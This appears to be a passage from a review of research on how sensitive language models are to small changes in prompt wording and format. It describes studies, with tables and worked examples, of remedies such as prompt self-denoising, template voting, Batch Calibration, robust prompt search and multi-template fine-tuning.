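Even a small restriction in plain English can make a model's answer much worse. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave models 40 requests for explanations and advice, with and without instructions such as not to use commas, bullet points or the word "the". A judge model then compared the responses. All seven instruction-tuned models wrote less comprehensive answers under the restrictions, with ratings 17% to 48% lower when GPT-4o was the judge. Banning commas shortened Llama 3.1 8B's responses from an average of 685 tokens to 297.

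In a sample from three models, the shorter, restricted answers kept only half of the facts in the unrestricted ones. Ten human evaluators, who didn't know which answers were restricted, also rated the restricted answers lower. The larger Llama 3.3 70B lost 35%, compared with 26% for the 8B model.

The researchers repeated the test with the base versions of three models, which have had pretraining but no instruction tuning:

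| Model | Change in comprehensiveness, base | Change, instruction-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +7% | −48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −8% | −26% |
| Mistral 7B | −11% | −17% |

The base models' answers were worse to begin with and had less room to decline, which may explain some of the difference. It is unlikely to explain Qwen's result, because its base version improved slightly. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning teaches models to give thorough answers in a few familiar styles, and that a model falls back on a short answer when an instruction rules out part of such a style. Telling Qwen not to open with phrases like "Certainly!" cut its responses from 448 words to 113, although the instruction didn't restrict the rest of the answer.

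The improbability of the text doesn't explain this well. The researchers had models write a normal answer and then rewrite it without commas or without "the". For Llama and Mistral, the base model's perplexity on the rewritten answers was only 1.15 to 1.51 times as high as on the normal ones. For Qwen, the short answers had a higher perplexity (5.6) than the thorough rewrites (5.1), so the model wasn't choosing the more probable text.

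Llama's rewrites kept 96% of the original length, Mistral's 91% and Qwen's 59%. When the models had to follow the restriction from the start, the figures were 49%, 52% and 13%. The models could therefore write longer answers under the same restrictions. However, the rewriting prompt also told them to stay comprehensive. Adding that instruction to the original request would show how much of the improvement came from having a draft.

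These results don't rule out unfamiliar prompts as a cause. The perplexities are for the answers, not the prompts, and a request to explain something without commas may be very rare in fine-tuning data even if every word in it is common. Unlike a typo, a restriction also changes the task, and a user who bans commas might reasonably expect simpler prose. The study therefore best supports the claim that fine-tuning can make a model fragile in ways its base version is not.

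### Causes tested by intervention

Interventions in both Zhu and colleagues' experiments and TokSuite's comparison of tokenizers support broken tokens as a cause of errors. Broken tokens can't be the only cause, because TokSuite's byte-level model also performed worse on altered prompts. Diverted attention has much weaker support as a separate cause, because restoring the attention alone never helped.

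The evidence that text probability affects accuracy is stronger for improbable outputs than for rare tasks. McCoy and colleagues tested the effect of improbable outputs experimentally, using sentences they chose. For rare tasks, the evidence is a correlation between accuracy and how often the tasks appear in web text, which may differ from the models' training data. Training two copies of a model, one with many more examples of a cipher that shifts letters by 2, would test the effect of task rarity directly.

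Copying hidden states is an intervention too, but it shows only which hidden states carry the difference between two prompts. Haller and colleagues found that true and false statements become harder to separate inside a model as perplexity rises, but this is a correlation. Comparing base and tuned models comes close to an intervention on fine-tuning, since each pair shares its pretraining, but it can't identify which part of the fine-tuning data or method made the answers so dependent on style.

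## Ways to make models less sensitive

Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step reduced its losses in Brittlebench only slightly, so researchers have tried more direct remedies. Some change the prompt or combine the model's answers when it is used, and others change how the model is trained. Users alter prompts in ways that developers don't anticipate, so a remedy is most useful if it also works on kinds of alteration that weren't used to develop it.

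### Cleaning the prompt first

The simplest remedy is to have the model repair a prompt before it acts on it. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, tested this on instructions for three classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Their procedure is called *iterative self-denoising*:

1. The model receives the damaged instruction with a request to restore it and a few examples.
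2. It writes a repaired version.
3. It repairs that version again, and stops when the text no longer changes or after five rounds.
4. It uses the final version to classify the texts.

The researchers damaged the instructions with two of the attack programs from PromptRobust. One changes letters, as in "Evaluane the sentiment", and the other replaces words, turning "Evaluate the sentiment" into "Estimating the emotion". A search chose the changes that did the most harm. These are the relative drops in accuracy, averaged over Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5-large:

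| Remedy | Changed letters | Replaced words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| Iterative self-denoising | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| The same, after fine-tuning the model to repair text | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| Majority vote over several repaired versions | 3.7% | 13.0% |
| Training the model to represent damaged and clean instructions alike | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| Replacing words to lower the perplexity | 11.0% | 18.2% |

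Self-denoising removed about four fifths of the performance drop caused by changed letters, but little more than a quarter of the drop caused by replaced words. This may be because a misspelling usually has an obvious correction, while a phrase with a replaced word, such as "Estimating the emotion", is hard to recognise as altered. Fine-tuning helped with replaced words, but the training pairs came from PromptRobust and another adversarial benchmark, so the model had probably been trained on the same kinds of changes. The result is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning would help with new kinds.

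The search apparently targeted the models without the repair step. An attacker who knew about that step could look for errors it doesn't fix. The step also can't recover lost information, such as the original order of two swapped digits.

### Voting and calibration

*Template ensembling* puts the same question to the model in several layouts and combines the answers by averaging their probabilities or counting votes. Suppose three layouts give "yes" probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. Averaging gives 0.43, so the answer is "no", but "yes" wins the vote by two to one. One bad layout can change the result more easily with averaging than with voting. Both methods need a separate run for each layout.

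Voting improves accuracy only if the variants fail on different questions. If each of three variants is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time when they all fail on the same questions. In Faghih and colleagues' tests, the most common answer to a reworded mathematics problem was about as accurate as the answer to the original, so voting may make answers more stable without making them more accurate.

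*Batch Calibration* corrects for a layout that makes one answer too likely on every question. It takes a batch of *B* questions in the same layout and subtracts each answer's average log-probability over the batch:

$$\hat{y}_i=\arg\max_{y}\Big[\log P(y\mid x_i)-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B}\log P(y\mid x_k)\Big]$$

Suppose the average log-probability is −0.3 for "yes" and −1.5 for "no", so the layout seems to favour "yes". On one question, the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "yes" and 0.4 to "no", which are log-probabilities of −0.51 and −0.92. Subtracting the averages gives −0.21 for "yes" and 0.58 for "no", so the answer changes to "no".

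The correction takes almost no extra computation and no labelled examples. The program estimates it afresh for every layout, so the correction should work even with unanticipated layouts. It can't help with a typo that misleads the model on a single question. It also requires a fixed list of answers and access to their probabilities, and it assumes that the answers are about equally common. If "yes" is correct for most questions, the method treats that true pattern as a bias.

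### Five methods under several distribution shifts

Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, compared both of these methods with three others on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The other three were:

- *Sensitivity-aware decoding*, which replaces random tokens in the prompt and penalises answers whose probability changes a lot.
- Fine-tuning on examples in varied formats. The researchers used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the model's original parameters fixed.
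- The same fine-tuning with a *consistency penalty*, which grows when the model gives different answer probabilities for equivalent prompts.

The tests covered eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The baseline was plain prompts with two worked examples, and the formats came from a grammar like FormatSpread's.

Batch Calibration significantly reduced the spread between formats in six of the eight models and raised accuracy in all eight. Averaging over layouts reduced the spread in four models but lowered accuracy, partly because a single layout sometimes did badly. Fine-tuning on varied formats gave the highest accuracy, but it reduced the spread in only one model and increased it in another. Adding a consistency penalty to this fine-tuning worsened both accuracy and spread.

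The best method depended on the conditions:

| Condition | Result |
| --- | --- |
| No shift | Batch Calibration reduced the spread most reliably, and fine-tuning was the most accurate |
| One answer correct for 90% of questions | Fine-tuning ranked first, and Batch Calibration fell from second place to third, behind plain prompts |
| New combinations of familiar format elements | Fine-tuning did about as well as before |
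| Fine-tuning data from a different source | Fine-tuning was less accurate than plain prompts |

The second row ranks the methods by how well they classified the texts, not by the spread, so it doesn't show which method made a model least sensitive when one answer was common. The last two rows cover only fine-tuning. The third row is weak evidence that the gains carry over to new formats, because fine-tuning had barely reduced sensitivity to familiar ones.

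Seleznyov and colleagues also found that the models were more sensitive to format when writing their answers than when a program compared the probabilities of the options. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation between formats was about 16 points with written answers and 1.5 with probabilities. Hua and colleagues found the opposite, but they used a language model to judge the written answers, while Seleznyov and colleagues required an exact match. Some of the instability may therefore come from exact matching, which rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form.

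GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 were much less sensitive than the small models on a subset of ten tasks:

| Model | Spread with plain prompts | Spread with majority voting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1 points | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.0 points | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.5 points | 2.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 points | 1.8 points |

Voting is one of the few methods here that work without access to a model's probabilities or parameters. It changed the accuracy of the two larger models by only 0.1 points. Even for these models, the spread on some tasks was 8 to 10 points before voting.

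### Searching for a stable instruction

Automatic prompt search tests many instructions and keeps the one with the best average score on a set of examples. *Robust Prompt Optimization for Large Language Models Against Distribution Shifts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that instructions chosen this way can fail when the mix of inputs changes, for example when analyzing customer reviews.

Li (2025), in *DRO-InstructZero*, therefore has the search maximise the worst-case average instead, using the DRO idea of a ball of distributions around the evaluation data:

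1. For each instruction tested, the program finds the distribution in the ball that gives the lowest expected score.
2. A statistical model uses the results so far to predict how well untested instructions would do, and how uncertain each prediction is.
3. The program tests the instruction with the most promising worst-case score and updates its predictions.
4. When it has used up its budget of queries, it keeps the instruction with the best worst case.

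Suppose 80% of the evaluation texts are formal and 20% informal. Instruction A scores 95% on formal texts and 55% on informal ones, while instruction B scores 80% and 75%. An ordinary search picks A because its average is higher, at 87% against 79%. If the ball includes mixes with up to 60% informal texts, A's worst-case average is 71% and B's is 77%, so the robust search picks B.

Li tested the method on rewriting text more formally, debugging code and translation, with the same number of queries as the ordinary search. The extent of the protection depends on the ball. A KL ball only reweights the evaluation texts, so the search can't account for typos that none of them contains. The method also protects only against changes in the inputs, not in the instruction itself. In *Beyond Magic Words*, Wan, Fu and colleagues (2026) instead search for instructions that still work when paraphrased.

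### An agent that makes prompts more specific

In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) rewrite each prompt instead of searching for one good instruction. They first had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each of 12,000 requests by paraphrasing, adding irrelevant context, changing the style, making the wording vaguer and introducing typos. Qwen-plus answered them all, and Grok 4 Fast graded the answers from 1 to 100.

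Requests with higher average scores had more stable scores, a relationship the researchers call a scaling law. This relationship is partly arithmetic. If ten versions of a request score 90 and an eleventh scores 35, the low score reduces the average from 90 to 85 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to about 16.

The researchers then looked for phrases that were typical of the high-scoring, stable requests. They found many technical terms and explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast", and built an agent that adds both to a prompt. It might turn "fix the code" into a request to debug it according to syntax standards, and then specify the form of the answer. These were the average scores and standard deviations from the grading model, with 2,000 samples per task:

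| Task | Average, before → after | Standard deviation, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing code | 77.2 → 83.2 | 13.0 → 7.7 |
| Logic puzzles | 73.5 → 80.3 | 14.2 → 9.5 |
| Mathematics | 75.7 → 78.5 | 13.1 → 10.1 |
| Health questions | 83.5 → 81.5 | 8.7 → 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 78.9 → 72.6 | 9.1 → 4.3 |

For code, the standard deviation of Rouge-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, fell from 3.24 to 1.92. The abstract reports this 40.7% drop as a reduction in variance, but variance is the square of the standard deviation, so it fell by about 65%.

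More detailed prompts leave the model fewer acceptable ways to respond, which would make the scores more uniform even if the model handled odd wording no better than before. In one example, the agent changed a request for a Python function that sorts a list to ask for the QuickSort algorithm, which the user hadn't asked for. The lower scores for creative writing suggest that such additions can make answers worse when the user would have welcomed variety. Xie and colleagues don't report testing the agent on a kind of alteration they hadn't used to derive its rules.

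### Training on several wordings

Training can also make a model less sensitive, without adding computation each time someone uses it. In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) compared several ways of doing this under the same conditions. The training data were about 417,000 examples from 48 datasets, including question answering, summaries and sentiment classification, and each dataset had several templates written by people. The 11 test datasets came from other kinds of task, such as commonsense reasoning, and had their own templates, so the test covered both new tasks and new wordings.

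Sadrieh fully fine-tuned two small base models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, and used LoRA to fine-tune two larger ones, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The simplest method shuffled all the examples and templates together. It had the highest average score for three of the four models, but didn't reliably make the answers to individual questions more consistent.

The thesis proposes a different way to combine what the model learns from each template. Training works by computing a *gradient*, which indicates how to change each parameter to improve the model's answers. When one batch contains the same examples in several templates, ordinary training averages the gradients. The new method, Prompt-TIES, combines them in three steps:

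1. For each template, it sets the smallest 20% of the gradient's values to zero.
2. For each parameter, it adds up the remaining values from all the templates and notes whether the total is positive or negative.
3. It averages only the values with the same sign as the total.

Suppose the values for one parameter are 0.6, 0.4, −0.5 and 0.1. The ordinary average is 0.15. If the first step removes the 0.1, the remaining values add up to a positive number, so the method averages only the positive values, 0.6 and 0.4, and uses 0.5. A second version, Prompt-DARE, removes 20% of the values at random and scales up the rest.

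The reason for this design is that, in Llama 3.2 1B, gradients from at least two of the five templates had opposite signs for 57% of the parameters. Random signs would give 94%, so the templates agreed much more than chance would predict, but averaging still reduced the gradient's size by a fifth.

To measure consistency, Sadrieh calculated how much the Rouge-L score for each example varied between templates, leaving out examples that the model failed under every template. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower variance is better:

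| Model | Average score, shuffled | Average score, Prompt-TIES | Variance, shuffled | Variance, Prompt-TIES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.522 | 0.500 | 0.114 | 0.067 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.548 | 0.541 | 0.124 | 0.056 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.658 | 0.643 | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.033 | 0.034 |

The variance roughly halved in the two small models, while the larger ones gained little or nothing. Sadrieh suggests that merging fails with LoRA because updates to its added matrices can't be combined parameter by parameter. But the larger models differ from the small ones in both size and training method, so fully fine-tuning one of them would test this explanation better.

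When both methods put all the templates in one batch, Llama 3.2 1B's variance on new examples from the *training* tasks was 0.015 with merging and 0.030 without. The average score was almost the same (0.679 with merging and 0.678 without). The probabilities of the model's first answer token also differed between templates by the same amount, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.026 in both cases. One would expect more consistent answers to come with more similar probabilities, so the halved variance is harder to interpret and needs an independent check.

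The method also needs more memory, because it keeps a separate gradient for each template. One training run with several templates took six to ten hours, using one H100 processor for the small models and four for the larger ones. The thesis doesn't test typos, so the gains may be limited to new templates.

### Why consistency penalties transfer poorly

A consistency penalty seems to target the problem directly. For two equivalent prompts with answer distributions *p*₁ and *p*₂, the training loss is

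$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{CE}_1+\mathrm{CE}_2+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_1,p_2)$$

The first two terms penalise wrong answers, the third penalises differences between the two distributions, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. In the thesis, this made Llama 3.2 1B more consistent mainly on the kinds of prompt it was trained on. On new examples from the training tasks, the divergence was 0.024, compared with 0.032 for shuffled training. On new tasks it was 0.088, slightly worse than the 0.084 for shuffled training.

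In a follow-up paper, *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) reached a similar conclusion. The gap between the best and worst templates was still 40–57% of performance, whichever method they used. The thesis had recommended shuffling the training data, but they recommended using one template per batch, which gave the most reliable gains for the worst template and raised Llama 3.2 1B's score on it from 0.210 to 0.363. This difference may be because the training templates in the thesis all shared the same expected answers. The order of the training data therefore probably matters less than using several templates.

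### Finding the part of an answer that changes

Comparing whole answers can hide an important mistake. A summary may keep nearly all its wording but name the wrong illness. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, a different team from the one that studied prompt search, therefore compare summaries piece by piece during training. Their method splits the summaries of the clean and altered texts at punctuation marks, matches pieces with similar meanings and measures how far each piece has drifted. If *n* pieces drift by *d*₁ to *dₙ*, and *m* is their average drift, the penalty is

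$$m+\frac{\log\left(e^{\beta d_1}+\dots+e^{\beta d_n}\right)}{\beta}$$

The first term is the average drift, and the second is close to the largest drift when β is high. With β = 10, the penalty is 0.54 if four pieces each drift by 0.2. If one piece drifts by 0.8 and the other three don't drift, the average is still 0.2 but the penalty is 1.0. Training therefore concentrates on the piece that drifted most. A further penalty keeps the LoRA updates small.

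The results on familiar datasets were mixed. The researchers fine-tuned BART, a small model for generating text, on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They report that their method lost 81% less Rouge-L than SMART, an older consistency method. That claim is based on an average loss of 0.12%, but the three losses they list for typos, synonyms and paraphrases average 0.26%, so the reduction is closer to 60%. Both methods lost less than 1% anyway, and SMART's summaries stayed slightly closer in meaning to the summaries of the clean texts.

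The researchers tested the same model on medical articles, which it had not trained on. Paraphrasing lowered Rouge-L by 6.6% with their method and by 13.9% with SMART. This is good evidence that the gain can carry over to a new subject. It doesn't show that the gain extends to a new kind of alteration, because training and testing used the same kinds. The main results compare whole summaries, so they don't show whether the method prevents errors in the most important facts.

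### When a small edit should change the answer

A model that answers "yes" to every prompt is perfectly consistent. Ordinary training penalises this behaviour, but a model could still learn to ignore small edits that change the correct answer, such as the change from "Is 7 greater than 5?" to "Is 3 greater than 5?"

Remedies applied when the model is used carry a similar risk. A model that cleans prompts might change "a bridge of their owl" to "a bridge of their own", even if the user wants an exact copy or is asking about the odd word. Agrawal and colleagues limited this risk by cleaning only the instruction, not the texts to be classified. Voting can also remove a correct answer. If the model overlooks the word "not" in two of three prompt layouts, the two wrong answers outvote the correct one.

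The training method CoIN aims to make a model's internal representations of equivalent prompts more similar and to separate those of prompts that look alike but have different answers. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that this worked when the correct answer followed the prompt, as it does in training. Equivalent prompts were then more similar than different ones by 0.74 to 0.79, compared with at most 0.063 for other methods. Without the answer, nearly all of that advantage disappeared. This is a serious weakness, because in actual use the model has to distinguish the prompts before it answers.

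Testing whether a model ignores irrelevant changes and responds to relevant ones requires two altered versions of each question, one with the same answer and one with a different answer. If a question counts as solved only when the model gets the original and both versions right, a model can't score well by ignoring changes or by overreacting to them. Spiess and colleagues' program tests come close to this design, since renaming a variable leaves the output unchanged while a new input usually changes it. Gemini 3 Pro did well on both, so its stability didn't come from ignoring edits. The remedies in this section would benefit from the same kind of test, because their developers mostly measured performance on alterations meant to leave the answer unchanged.
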